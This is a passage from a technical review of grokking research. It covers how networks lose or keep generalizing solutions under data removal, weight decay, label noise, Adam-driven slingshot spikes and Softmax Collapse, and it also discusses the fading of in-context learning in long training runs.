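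The lower threshold is the relevant one for stability. A network that already computes the rule can lose around nine-tenths of its training pairs and still get most of the pairs outside its training set right. At some of these training set sizes, a new network would probably not find the rule. In every run of the main sweep, the network that started from the rule ended with a lower training loss than one that started from random weights on the same data. A good solution therefore existed for the new networks, but training did not reach it.

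The distinction also explains an apparent conflict over weight decay. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, found that stronger decay allows a two-layer network to generalize from less data, but they trained for only 2,000 steps. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a formula to a sweep of 384 configurations in which the time to generalize is proportional to D^(−2.04)·λ^(−0.64), where D is the fraction of the data used for training and λ is the weight decay. Halving the data makes generalization take about four times as long, and halving the decay makes it take about 1.6 times as long. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, runs that would have generalized later count as failures, so the minimum amount of data needed appears to depend on weight decay.

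Thresholds in weight decay have the same problem. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) estimates that modular addition needs a decay strength of about 0.016 to grok within a fixed number of steps. Kataria puts the boundary near 1, about 60 times higher, and says generalization below it is suppressed "regardless of training duration". That claim is too strong, because the study counts any run that hasn't generalized by 150,000 steps as a failure. Neither estimate contradicts the ungrokking curves, which measure where training settles when the network has already learned the rule.

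### How ungrokking differs from catastrophic forgetting

Varma and colleagues regard ungrokking as a special case of catastrophic forgetting with more precise predictions. Catastrophic forgetting ordinarily happens when a network learns something new. In ungrokking, the experimenter only removes training examples, and the theory predicts a sharp threshold in the number that remain. The network abandons the general rule, even though it still fits every remaining example, because a more efficient solution has become available.

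*When Data Falls Short* describes a more typical case, in which networks grok addition or subtraction with one modulus and then train on another. Accuracy on the old modulus drops immediately and sharply, while accuracy on the new one rises quickly, without the usual delay. The two tasks are compatible because the input includes the modulus, so a single network could handle both. The network loses the old task because the training data no longer requires it. In the ungrokking experiment, by contrast, a tenth of the pairs was enough to preserve most of the rule's accuracy on the rest.

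Knowledge distillation, which trains a network to match the output probabilities of an already trained "teacher", largely prevents the forgetting. The network keeps near-perfect accuracy on the old modulus while learning the new one, so the rapid forgetting is not due to limited capacity.

Distillation also helps new networks generalize from small datasets. Networks trained on 20% of the pairs for modulus 107, about 2,300 pairs, did not generalize in 30,000 steps of ordinary training. When trained with a teacher that had grokked modulus 113, they generalized rapidly, even without weight decay. The paper describes this as grokking below the critical threshold, but 20% is well above the 6% to 8% at which Varma's networks lost part of their accuracy. The teacher probably helps the student find a solution that ordinary training could have maintained.

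*When Data Falls Short* takes the growing weight norm in its experiments as evidence against explanations of grokking based on shrinking norms. This is weak evidence against the circuit efficiency theory, which compares the norms that two circuits need to produce equal outputs. Under that theory, the total norm can still rise if the outputs grow. The theory also doesn't cover the runs without weight decay.

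### The theory's dependence on weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is its reliance on weight decay, since some networks grok without any. They suggest that gradient descent may have an implicit regularizing effect, meaning that it favors some solutions even when the loss contains no penalty. If this effect also favors generalizing circuits, it would add to the effect of weight decay. Grokking would then slow down as weight decay weakens but not stop, which matches what researchers observe.

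The reply is plausible for grokking, but it doesn't settle what happens to a solution afterward. If the implicit effect favors low-norm circuits, networks trained without weight decay should keep the rule on large datasets and lose it slowly on small ones. Anti-grokking does not fit this prediction easily, because test accuracy falls even though the training set does not shrink. Prakash and Martin make the narrower point that the collapse they observed without weight decay lies outside the theory's assumptions. That collapse therefore neither confirms nor refutes the theory for training with weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest extending their account to in-context learning, which can also fade during long training without weight decay.

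Dataset size can also matter without weight decay, because of rounding errors. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* reports training without regularization in which generalization stops when these errors begin to disrupt the softmax. This happens earlier with smaller datasets, which are easier to overfit, and earlier with 32-bit than with 64-bit numbers. When the dataset is small enough, it happens before test accuracy has improved at all. A data threshold alone is therefore not evidence for circuit efficiency. More precise arithmetic could help distinguish the two explanations, since it should move the threshold only if rounding causes it.

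A more direct test is to let a network grok with weight decay and then remove the decay. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) does this with a transformer trained on Dyck sequences, which are strings of correctly nested brackets. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. When weight decay stayed on, it continued to compress and re-encode the solution, but the network did not need it to keep giving correct answers. This is good evidence that the rule does not collapse as soon as weight decay is removed, but it does not rule out slow drift over millions of steps.

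### Wrong labels

Corrupting labels is a harsher test than removing examples, because wrong labels contradict the rule the network has learned. No published experiment appears to have corrupted the training labels after a network grokked. The closest evidence comes from networks trained with some wrong labels from the start.

Doshi and colleagues trained a two-layer network on half of the pairs for addition modulo 97, with random answers for 35% of those pairs. Without weight decay, the network learned the rule and also memorized the wrong answers, so training and test accuracy were both close to 100%. With strong decay, it first reached high accuracy on both sets. Training accuracy then dropped suddenly from 100% to about 65%, while test accuracy stayed at 100%. The network had replaced the memorized wrong answers with the true sums.

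In this network, the rule and the exceptions used largely separate neurons. The weights of the neurons that carried the rule varied as a wave of mainly one frequency, while those of the memorizing neurons showed no such regularity. When Doshi and colleagues removed the irregular neurons one by one, accuracy on the corrupted pairs fell and test accuracy stayed high. Removing the regular neurons had the opposite effect. This supports the idea of separate circuits that can grow or shrink independently.

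Suppose 360 of the 3,600 pairs receive wrong labels after grokking. With the invented figures from the earlier example, memorizing every pair still requires a squared norm of 3,600. Keeping the rule and memorizing only the exceptions requires about 900 + 360 = 1,260 if the circuits use separate weights, and perhaps somewhat more because the exceptions have to override the rule. The rule should therefore survive as long as the number of correctly labeled pairs stays above the critical size. Below that size, corrupting labels should have much the same effect as deleting pairs.

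A grokked network would probably memorize wrong labels quickly. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) finds that networks starting from random weights memorize wrong labels faster than correct ones, especially when wrong labels are rare, and still grok later. Whether a grokked network would do the same is untested.

Weight decay can also destroy the rule. Doshi and colleagues trained a network with a decay strength of 20 and a learning rate of 0.01, so decay removed a fifth of every weight at each step. The network generalized, but then its weights shrank toward zero, and both training and test accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. Because the network squares the inputs to its hidden units, the gradients that would rebuild the weights also vanish as the weights shrink. In ungrokking and anti-grokking, by contrast, the network still fits the training data.

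### Deliberate forgetting and fine-tuning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples without retraining from scratch. In *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) compared two checkpoints from the same training runs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They saved one at the usual early stopping point and the other after a late rise in test accuracy, then applied the same unlearning methods to both. They tried to make the models forget 15% or 50% of the images in two of the classes.

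The networks were a ResNet and a simpler convolutional network (CNN). SCRUB trains the network to imitate its original outputs on the retained images and to depart from them on the others. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the images to forget. The changes in test accuracy for the 15% case were:

| Network and method | Early checkpoint | Grokked checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, SCRUB | 73.7% to 73.1% | 80.7% to 81.9% |
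| ResNet, gradient ascent | 73.7% to 69.7% | 80.7% to 80.4% |
| ResNet, fine-tuning | 73.7% to 32.2% | 80.7% to 70.7% |
| CNN, SCRUB | 51.7% to 23.2% | 64.9% to 27.9% |
| CNN, gradient ascent | 51.7% to 11.8% | 64.9% to 17.2% |

The ResNet result with SCRUB is close to ideal. Accuracy on the images to forget fell from 100% to 79.5%, slightly below the test accuracy of 81.9%, so the network classified them about as well as images it had never seen. It also kept its general ability. The early checkpoint barely changed on either measure.

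The CNN results do not support Liang and Li's conclusion that grokked networks suffer less collateral damage. The grokked CNN ends with higher test accuracy only because it started higher. Under SCRUB it loses 37 points, compared with 29 for the early checkpoint, and both keep a little under half of their original accuracy. Grokking also does not protect a network from a sufficiently destructive update. When 50% of the two classes must be forgotten, gradient ascent leaves both ResNet checkpoints at 12% to 16% test accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

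The comparison is also weak evidence about grokking itself. The early ResNet classified only 79% of the retained training images correctly, so it had not yet fitted its data and was not in the pre-grokking phase as most studies define it. This underfitting may also explain the mechanism that Liang and Li propose. In the early ResNet, the gradients from the images to forget and from the retained images pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, compared with 0.426 in the grokked one. A network that is still learning to distinguish the classes would improve on both groups through the same changes, whether or not it later grokked. A better control would be a network that fits the training images perfectly but has not yet generalized.

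The fine-tuning row is odd, because the early ResNet ended up with 97% accuracy on the images it should have forgotten and only 30% on the images it should have retained. Training only on the images to be forgotten would produce that pattern. If so, the row is an accidental test of narrow fine-tuning, and the grokked ResNet withstood it much better, with 88% accuracy on the retained images.

Few studies directly test fine-tuning on grokked networks. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) takes a transformer that has grokked two-hop questions and teaches it 2,000 new facts. To prevent catastrophic forgetting, the fine-tuning data also include 8,000 of the original facts, along with the two-hop questions that those facts can answer. This design suits a test of whether the network applies its reasoning to new facts, but it cannot show how much of the old ability would survive fine-tuning on the new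 facts alone.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tunes a language model on corrupted examples of the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence with two names. The changes were concentrated in the attention heads that already performed the task. This indicates that fine-tuning can damage a working mechanism directly, without building a competing one elsewhere in the network. The result is only suggestive, because the model had not grokked in the sense used here.

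### New data and the effective learning rate

When a dataset grows, the usual problem is that the network's earlier solution changes too little. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, trained image classifiers on 10% or 50% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs and then on the full set for another 70. With ordinary training, these networks generalized worse than networks trained on all the data from the start. Learning from the first images made it harder for them to learn better features later.

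Lyle and colleagues closed the gap by temporarily raising the effective learning rate, which for Adam is the learning rate divided by the weight norm. This is a measure of how large each step is relative to the weights, and it falls as the weights grow. To raise it, they held the norm roughly constant and increased the learning rate again when the data changed. The same method could trigger grokking on modular addition after several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for grokking. This required raising the rate to 0.01, as 0.001 was not enough.

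One of these results is relevant to long training on unchanged data. A transformer trained on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 117, with the norm held constant and the learning rate reduced after its peak, quickly reached perfect test accuracy and still had it after a million steps. That is a long run for modular addition, and its stability fits the view that unchecked weight growth contributes to anti-grokking. The low final learning rate may also have helped by limiting drift.

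Lyle and colleagues did not test whether a high effective learning rate can destroy a generalizing solution, but their explanation implies that it could, because large steps that replace poor features would also replace good ones if the data no longer favored them. Varma and colleagues used a single learning rate, 0.001, in their ungrokking experiments. Repeating those experiments with a fixed norm and several learning rates would show whether smaller steps preserve the generalizing solution after the dataset shrinks or only delay its loss.

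## Training runs that fluctuate between memorizing and generalizing

A network could also alternate between generalizing and memorizing, rather than losing the generalizing solution permanently. A sudden drop in test accuracy is not enough to show this, because a single oversized update may have disturbed the weights for a few hundred steps until training repaired them. Training accuracy usually distinguishes the two cases, since it stays high if the network has gone back to memorizing but drops if the weights were disturbed.

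### Middling accuracy near the critical dataset size

Alternation seems most likely near the critical dataset size, where the memorizing and generalizing circuits need about the same weight norm. Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on modular addition with 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, using ten random initializations for each. They chose sizes somewhat above their estimate of the critical size because the time to generalize grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks. They relied on differences between initializations to make the two circuits evenly matched in a few runs.

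At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, one of them at a test accuracy of 83%. Many others hovered around an intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs, or paused at several levels, before generalizing fully. Varma and colleagues suspect that each rise comes from a new generalizing circuit that is more efficient than the previous ones but slower to learn. They also guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalized fully with more training, which would make semi-grokking mostly a slow form of grokking. Theories of noise-driven escape allow a network to hop at random between two long-lived states, but this would produce long flat stretches at both levels, a pattern Varma and colleagues do not describe. The ungrokking runs that settled at around 70% are better evidence that training can stabilize at a mixture of the memorizing and generalizing circuits.

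The run that ended at 83% also had several brief spikes in test accuracy before it settled, and its training loss kept fluctuating within a fixed range. Varma and colleagues explain neither observation. Small disturbances could have caused the spikes without the network switching solutions. Test accuracy is very sensitive to the balance between two evenly matched circuits, so a disturbance with no visible effect on a fully grokked network's accuracy could change it a lot here. Measuring each circuit's share of the output during a spike would show whether the balance had shifted for long.

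### The slingshot cycle

Regular spikes are common in networks that train for a long time without weight decay. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. The network fitted its training data by about step 300, and its test accuracy began to improve after about 100,000 steps. Late in training, it went through a repeating cycle:

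1. The weight norm of the last layer grows rapidly. The training loss is close to zero, and the features (the values that earlier layers pass on) barely change.
2. The training loss spikes, and the network misclassifies some training examples. The curvature of the loss along the direction of the update peaks at about the same time.
3. The norm levels off. The loss fluctuates widely, and the features change quickly.
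4. The network fits its training data again, and the norm resumes its growth.

Thilak and colleagues found this cycle in transformers, convolutional networks and even purely linear networks. It appeared with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, which scale their steps using a running average of squared gradients. It did not appear with Adagrad, which uses a running total that never shrinks, or with SGD, with or without momentum.

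### How a tiny gradient produces a large step

Adam changes each weight by roughly η·m/(√v + ε). Here m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If the gradient stays at the same value for a while, m and √v both approach its size and nearly cancel. With a learning rate of 0.001, the steps are:

| Steady gradient | Plain gradient descent | Adam, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Adam, ε = 10⁻⁵ |
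|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.00099 | 0.00009 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0005 | 0.000001 |

When the gradient is one millionth, Adam's step is about a million times as long as that of plain gradient descent. The transformer in the division experiment has about 450,000 weights. If each moves by 0.001 in a single step, the weight vector moves a distance of 0.001 × √450,000, or about 0.67. Late in training, steps are usually smaller because gradients that keep changing sign cancel in m. The risk of a large step rises when many gradients keep the same sign for several steps.

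Dividing by √v also lowers the maximum curvature at which training is stable. The limit is 2/η for plain gradient descent and roughly 2(√v + ε)/η for Adam. With η = 0.001, it falls from 2,000 to 0.002 when √v is 10⁻⁶. If the gradients vanish, √v halves about every 70 steps at the settings Thilak and colleagues used, and the limit falls toward 0.00002. The curvature of the loss also falls as the outputs grow, but if it falls more slowly than the limit, an update eventually overshoots and the loss jumps. The large gradients that follow raise v, which makes training stable again until v has decayed.

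Experiments with ε fit this explanation. Smaller values of ε produced more cycles, and an ε of 10⁻⁵ produced none. The network with the largest ε also failed to generalize in 500,000 steps, which Thilak and colleagues take as a sign that grokking and slingshots occur together. But a large ε also shortens every late step, as the last column of the table shows. Slow learning alone could explain the failure, so this experiment does not show that the network needed the spikes.

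### Softmax Collapse

Gradients can also vanish suddenly through Softmax Collapse, a rounding failure that *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* describes. Softmax divides the exponential of each output by the sum of all the exponentials. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct answer's output is about 16.6 above the others, their exponentials are too small to change the sum. The computed probability is then exactly 1, the loss on that example is exactly 0, and the correct answer's output receives no gradient. Networks without weight decay tend toward this state because their outputs keep growing after they fit the training data perfectly.

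The paper reports the number of collapsed training examples at every epoch for a network with two hidden layers trained on addition modulo 113. On larger datasets, the collapse began partway through generalization and stopped it there. Computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers delayed the collapse by raising the threshold from about 16.6 to about 36.7, and the network reached a higher test accuracy. In another experiment, cutting off the gradients from the correct answers at epoch 6,000, when a network was partway through generalizing, stopped learning much as a natural collapse does.

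Such a network is stuck at an intermediate test accuracy, so its curve can look like semi-grokking. But semi-grokking comes from a balance between two circuits, which is absent here. Using more precise arithmetic should again distinguish the two cases, because it should restart learning only in the collapsed network.

If a network generalizes and then undergoes Softmax Collapse, its test accuracy may stay high only because most of its gradients are zero. A long, flat test accuracy curve without weight decay is therefore weak evidence that the generalizing solution is an attractor, unless the experimenter has checked how many training examples have collapsed.

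With Adam, the frozen state may not last. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) traces the slingshot cycle to the 32-bit threshold. While examples are above it, their gradients are zero and v decays. When some of them slip back below it, their gradients return, and Adam divides these by a very small denominator. The resulting step makes the loss spike and raises v again. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reports that the spikes disappear in 64-bit training, even when only the final outputs and the loss use 64-bit numbers. Because the rest of the training procedure stays the same, this is strong evidence that 32-bit precision triggers the spikes. Most slingshots are therefore weak evidence about whether a generalizing solution is stable, since they would not occur if the same loss were calculated more precisely.

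Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, give slingshots a larger role. They argue that the generalizing solution lies in a sharply curved region that Adam cannot enter until fluctuating gradients have raised v, which raises the curvature Adam can tolerate. For addition modulo 41, they measured a curvature 721 times the initial limit. However, they calculated that limit from ε alone, so even small gradients would raise it greatly. Their account also implies that a network could be pushed out of the generalizing solution once its gradients shrink and v falls. Weight decay might prevent this, because its constant pull on the weights keeps the gradients from vanishing. A good test would be to repeat the experiment in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, which removed weight decay after grokking, with 64-bit arithmetic and a much longer run.

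### Test accuracy across the cycles

Before a network has generalized, a slingshot can coincide with a real change of solution. When Thilak and colleagues trained networks without regularization, test accuracy rose almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots. The earlier layers of these networks also ended up farther from their starting weights than those of networks without slingshots. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* suggests that this happens because the large update moves the network out of Softmax Collapse and lets it learn again.

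The benefit is less clear for images. A vision transformer trained on all of CIFAR-10 reached its best test accuracy very late, in the epochs after a slingshot, but with some learning rates and dataset sizes, the best result came before the first slingshot. Thilak and colleagues compared the highest test accuracy that each run reached. That measure favors runs that fluctuate, since it counts a peak even if the accuracy does not stay there.

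Training can remain unstable after a network has generalized. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and on combining permutations of five objects, usually with a weight decay of 1. After generalization, on both the training and test data, the loss periodically rose and fell back while accuracy fell and recovered. The weights changed direction abruptly during these episodes and very little between them.

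These networks were not returning to memorization, because training accuracy fell along with test accuracy and both recovered. The weights may not have returned to the same place, however, since a network could relearn the addition rule using different frequencies and reach the same accuracy. Neither Thilak and colleagues nor Notsawo and colleagues compared the frequencies before and after a spike, so it is unclear whether the original solution survives.

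Networks do not need the spikes to generalize. When Notsawo and colleagues capped gradient size, the spikes became smaller and generalization took longer, but it still happened. Thilak and colleagues reached similar test accuracy faster with weight decay, which removed the slingshot pattern but left some instability in the loss. According to *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, when weight decay already controls the norm, spikes only slow and impair grokking. In its experiments, networks with a corrected loss grokked faster from all five random starts. Slingshots therefore seem useful mainly when nothing else limits weight growth.

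Notsawo and colleagues also used early oscillations to predict grokking. Across many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, the strength of the oscillations in the training loss during the first 400 steps correlated with test accuracy at step 10,000. Learning rate and weight decay affect both the oscillations and the accuracy, so the oscillations may not cause the later improvement. It is still unknown whether early oscillations also predict a later loss of generalization.

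### Periodic training with normalization layers

Weight decay suppresses slingshots but can cause a different cycle in networks with normalization layers. Batch normalization rescales the inputs to each unit using their mean and spread in the current minibatch, so multiplying the preceding weights by a constant does not change the network's outputs, but it does change training. With plain SGD, the effective learning rate is η/ρ², where η is the learning rate and ρ is the weight norm, so halving the norm makes each step four times as large relative to the weights.

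Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training*, derive how the norm changes from one step to the next:

ρ²(next) = (1 − ηλ)²·ρ² + η²g²/ρ²

Here λ is the strength of weight decay, and g is the size the gradient would have if the weights were rescaled to a norm of 1. The first term shrinks the norm. The second increases it, because the gradient is always at right angles to the weights, so a gradient step makes the weight vector longer.

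While the training loss is high, the effect of the gradients outweighs weight decay and the weight norm grows. When the network approaches zero training error, its gradients become small and weight decay starts to shrink the norm. As the norm shrinks, the effective learning rate rises until a few very large steps move the network out of the low-loss region. The loss and gradients then jump, and the norm grows quickly. This lowers the effective learning rate, which allows the network to fit its data again.

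One convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay strength of 0.001, broke down in this way at about epoch 200, or after 78,000 steps. Decay alone would take 100,000 steps to shrink these weights by a factor of e, so the timing fits the explanation. The cycle disappeared when Lobacheva and colleagues held the norm fixed. They also observed it with full-batch gradient descent, so minibatch noise is not necessary to cause it.

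Lobacheva and colleagues found that these networks change solutions during training by comparing checkpoints from different periods in two ways. First, they compared the direction of the weights, which stayed nearly the same within a period but moved further away after every breakdown. Second, they combined the predictions of two checkpoints, which reduces the test error only if the checkpoints make different mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the reduction soon matched that from combining two independently trained networks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, later solutions remained more closely related to earlier ones.

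Yet the network moves from one generalizing solution to another. After it recovered from each of the early breakdowns, its test error was lower than before. Judged by test accuracy alone, such a network is stable apart from brief dips.

Ordinary training rarely shows this cycle because it ends too early and lowers the learning rate along the way. Long grokking experiments often keep the learning rate constant, so those that combine normalization with weight decay could show it. Lobacheva and colleagues also found periodic behavior with Adam and with other kinds of normalization. If test accuracy falls in such a run, an experimenter should check whether training accuracy fell too, and continue long enough to see whether both recover.

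### Language models that switch grammatical rules

Small language models that learn grammar show the clearest switching back and forth between solutions. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers from scratch on synthetic sentences to turn statements into questions. The correct, hierarchical rule moves the main auxiliary verb, so "The dog that can swim will bark" becomes "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler, linear rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

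The hierarchical and linear rules give the same answer to every question in the training data. Qin and colleagues therefore tested the models on sentences where the answers differ, so that a model following the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one following the linear rule scores 0%. Over 300,000 steps, accuracy on these sentences swung widely in some runs. Accuracy on new sentences of the training type stayed stable and reached 100%, so an ordinary test set would not have shown these swings.

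Qin and colleagues measured the swings by saving each model every 2,000 steps and averaging the absolute change in accuracy between consecutive checkpoints. With about 150 checkpoints, a single switch from 0% to 100% gives a score of about 0.007, while moving between 20% and 80% at every checkpoint gives 0.6. The score does not distinguish a few complete switches from many small changes, since three complete switches and 150 changes of two percentage points both give 0.02. The accuracy curves of individual runs show large swings, but an accuracy of 50% may mean that a model applies each rule to some of the sentences.

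Whether a run settled depended on its data. The models learned to repeat statements in addition to the questions. Qin and colleagues varied the number of sentence structures among those statements, with 50 random starts for each dataset. With fewer than five structures, the models were stable but memorized patterns for the structures they had seen. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. When the data mixed statements that favored different rules, more runs were unstable, and those that did settle ended near either 100% or 0%.

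Qin and colleagues suggest that a similar competition between memorization and a rule may produce ordinary grokking. The comparison is limited because the questions don't favor one grammatical rule over another. In modular addition with weight decay, by contrast, the solution with the smaller norm has an advantage except near the critical dataset size, and even there Varma and colleagues mostly observed plateaus and rises. The learning rate in the grammar experiments also fell steadily during training, so some runs may have settled partly because their steps became smaller. Extending the stable runs at a constant learning rate would show how stable the models' rules are.

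### Dips after grokking in recent experiments

Some networks repeatedly reach high test accuracy before maintaining it. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes training on strings of nested brackets with a high learning rate of 0.01, in which accuracy crossed the grokking threshold more than 80 times. One run first exceeded 98% at step 900 but did not stay there until step 11,900. If most of the crossings came between those two points, they were only about 140 steps apart, which looks more like overshooting around a solution than repeatedly forgetting and relearning it. The paper's modular arithmetic experiments showed nothing similar. A stability test should start only after accuracy has stayed high for some time, because otherwise this run would count as having lost its solution shortly after step 900.

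*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) studies networks trained with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of each update across the different directions of a weight matrix. Under its stricter criterion, a network has grokked after six consecutive checks with at least 95% accuracy, and has collapsed only if training and test accuracy both then fall below 90%. This excludes anti-grokking by definition, since an anti-grokking network still fits its training data.

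The monitoring could also miss brief drops in test accuracy that don't affect training accuracy, because it checks training accuracy at every update but normally checks test accuracy only every 100 updates. The paper chose its five runs to study the mechanism, so they do not show how often such collapses happen. For three random starts, the plan was to record 200 more updates after the collapse, which may be too few to tell a lasting loss from a temporary one. By comparison, the MNIST collapse that Prakash and Martin observed lasted millions of steps, far too long for a single spike to explain.

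## In-context learning that appears and then fades in long training

Several groups outside the study of anti-grokking have also seen a general strategy, in-context learning, appear and then fade during long training. A network using in-context learning answers from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The alternative is in-weights learning, in which the network answers from associations stored in its weights during training. In-context learning is more general because it also works for associations that were not in the training data.

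### Telling the two strategies apart

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to label handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. The network receives eight labeled images, then a ninth image, the query, whose label it must predict. Three of the eight images show the same character as the query, usually in a different drawing, and three show a second character as a distractor. The default training set has 1,600 characters with 20 drawings each, and every character keeps its label throughout training. The network can therefore either copy the label of a matching image in the prompt or retrieve the label from its weights.

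Both strategies give the right answer on the training prompts, so only other prompts can distinguish them. Suppose that character X always had label 23 in training, that Y always had 24, and that the query shows X:

| Test prompt | Pairs in the prompt | Answer from the prompt | Answer from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | X with 23, Y with 24 | 23 | 23 |
| New labels | X with 0, Y with 1 | 0 | No help |
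| No match | Other characters with their usual labels | No help | 23 |
| Label only | Other characters, one of them with 23 | No help | 23 |
| Flipped labels | X with 24, Y with 23 | 24 | 23 |

The main test of in-context learning uses new labels. Its scoring considers only the outputs 0 and 1, so guessing gets 50%.

### Fifty million steps

Earlier work with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning reached its peak. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the new-label prompts rose, then gradually declined until in-context learning disappeared. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling, and accuracy on the no-match prompts slowly rose.

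Training almost never repeated a prompt, since it used about 1.6 billion of more than 10²⁷ possible prompts. But it used each of the 32,000 images about 450,000 times, so the network had ample opportunity to memorize their labels. Overly large updates late in training probably didn't cause the fading, because the learning rate had fallen below 1% of its maximum by the end.

In the 2023 experiments, in-context learning faded at every network depth tested, though with only two random starts per setting. It also faded when the images were replaced with word embeddings from LLaMA, a family of language models. Using more characters made the decline more gradual. Making some characters much more common than others had the same effect and also delayed the peak, but an extreme imbalance prevented in-context learning from appearing at all. Natural language has many rare words and a similar imbalance,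 so any fading in a language model might take very long to show. The experiments did not include large language models.

Adding weight decay slowed the decline of in-context learning. At a suitable strength, in-context learning lasted to the end of the run, and in-weights learning faded instead. Singh and colleagues conclude that in-context learning needs a smaller weight norm than in-weights learning, much as generalizing circuits do in the circuit efficiency theory. With weight decay above 0.0001, in-context learning still faded, and in-weights learning did not replace it.

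The penalty did not stop the fading when applied only to the attention layers, but it helped when applied only to the image encoder or only to the MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately). Earlier research suggests that MLP layers store much of what a network memorizes, so the penalty may work mainly by hindering memorization. That would protect in-context learning even if its total norm were no smaller than that of memorization.

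### The strategy that takes over

The strategy that replaces in-context learning combines recall with information from the prompt. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the fading in a transformer with only two attention layers and no MLP layers. They used 12,800 characters and prompts with two labeled images. At the end of training, the network chose the right label on 98.7% of the label-only prompts, but it did barely better than chance when the correct label was missing from the prompt. It had learned to pick whichever label in the prompt belonged to the query's character, regardless of which image that label was paired with. They call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

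The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training prompts, or roughly 94,000 to 625,000 steps. When labels were flipped, the network at first mostly followed the prompt, then split evenly between the prompt's label and the one from training, and finally always gave the label from training.

Most of the circuit survived the switch away from in-context learning. During in-context learning, attention heads in the first layer pass information from each image to the label after it. Heads in the second layer find the label whose image matches the query and copy it to the output. Later, each position in the first-layer heads attends to itself instead, so each label carries information only about itself. The second layer still finds a match and copies it. When Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the final one, the checkpoints behaved almost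 as before, except those from the very start of training. When they froze the first layer at some point in training, the network's behavior stopped changing.

The shared second layer also helps in-context learning to form. On prompts with random labels, where only in-context learning works, a new network was stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when given the second layer and output weights from the end of an ordinary run. Those weights might have helped because of the in-context learning earlier in that run, so the 2025 study repeated the test with a network trained only on label-only prompts. Its second layer also worked, but only if taken between about 10 million and 32 million prompts into training. Once such a network had fully learned the replacement strategy, further training on ordinary prompts did not produce in-context learning, so the switch seems to be one-way under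 these conditions.

A small mathematical model captures the competition. In simplified form, its loss is

(E₁ + μ)·E₂ + α·C

where E₁ and E₂ are the errors of in-context learning and its replacement, and C is large when the network maintains both. If μ is above zero, only the replacement can bring the loss to zero. If μ is zero, either can, and the strategy that forms faster remains.

In-context learning has to match the query to a different drawing of the same character, while the strategy that replaces it can use what the network has learned from all 20 drawings. Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage by making the matching image in the prompt an exact copy of the query, and in-context learning then persisted. It also showed no decline in a 12-layer network like the one from 2023, although the comparison run at that size had not yet fully lost it. This is some of the best experimental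 evidence about why in-context learning fades, because the change affected how well one strategy could perform and left the other's task the same.

### A better fit to the training distribution

The same explanation works for a very different task. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. The network can estimate these probabilities by counting pairs of neighboring symbols in the prompt, which works for any chain, or it can identify which training chain produced the prompt and use stored probabilities. The paper calls the first approach inference and the second retrieval.

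Retrieval is more accurate on the training chains because it requires less information from the sequence. Identifying one of 64 equally likely chains takes only six bits. Inference requires estimating ten next-symbol probabilities for each of the ten symbols, and each symbol appears only about 51 times in a sequence of 512.

With 128 chains, the error on both training chains and new chains dropped sharply at about 600 steps, then rose again on only the new chains. Park and colleagues described the network's outputs as a weighted mixture of four algorithms, two for inference and two for retrieval. The weights, fitted on training chains alone, predicted the later rise in error on new chains. A mixture can fit the outputs without matching the network's internal computation, but some internal evidence supports this one. Park and colleagues could reconstruct the training chains' probabilities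 from MLP neurons after retrieval had returned, but not while inference was dominant.

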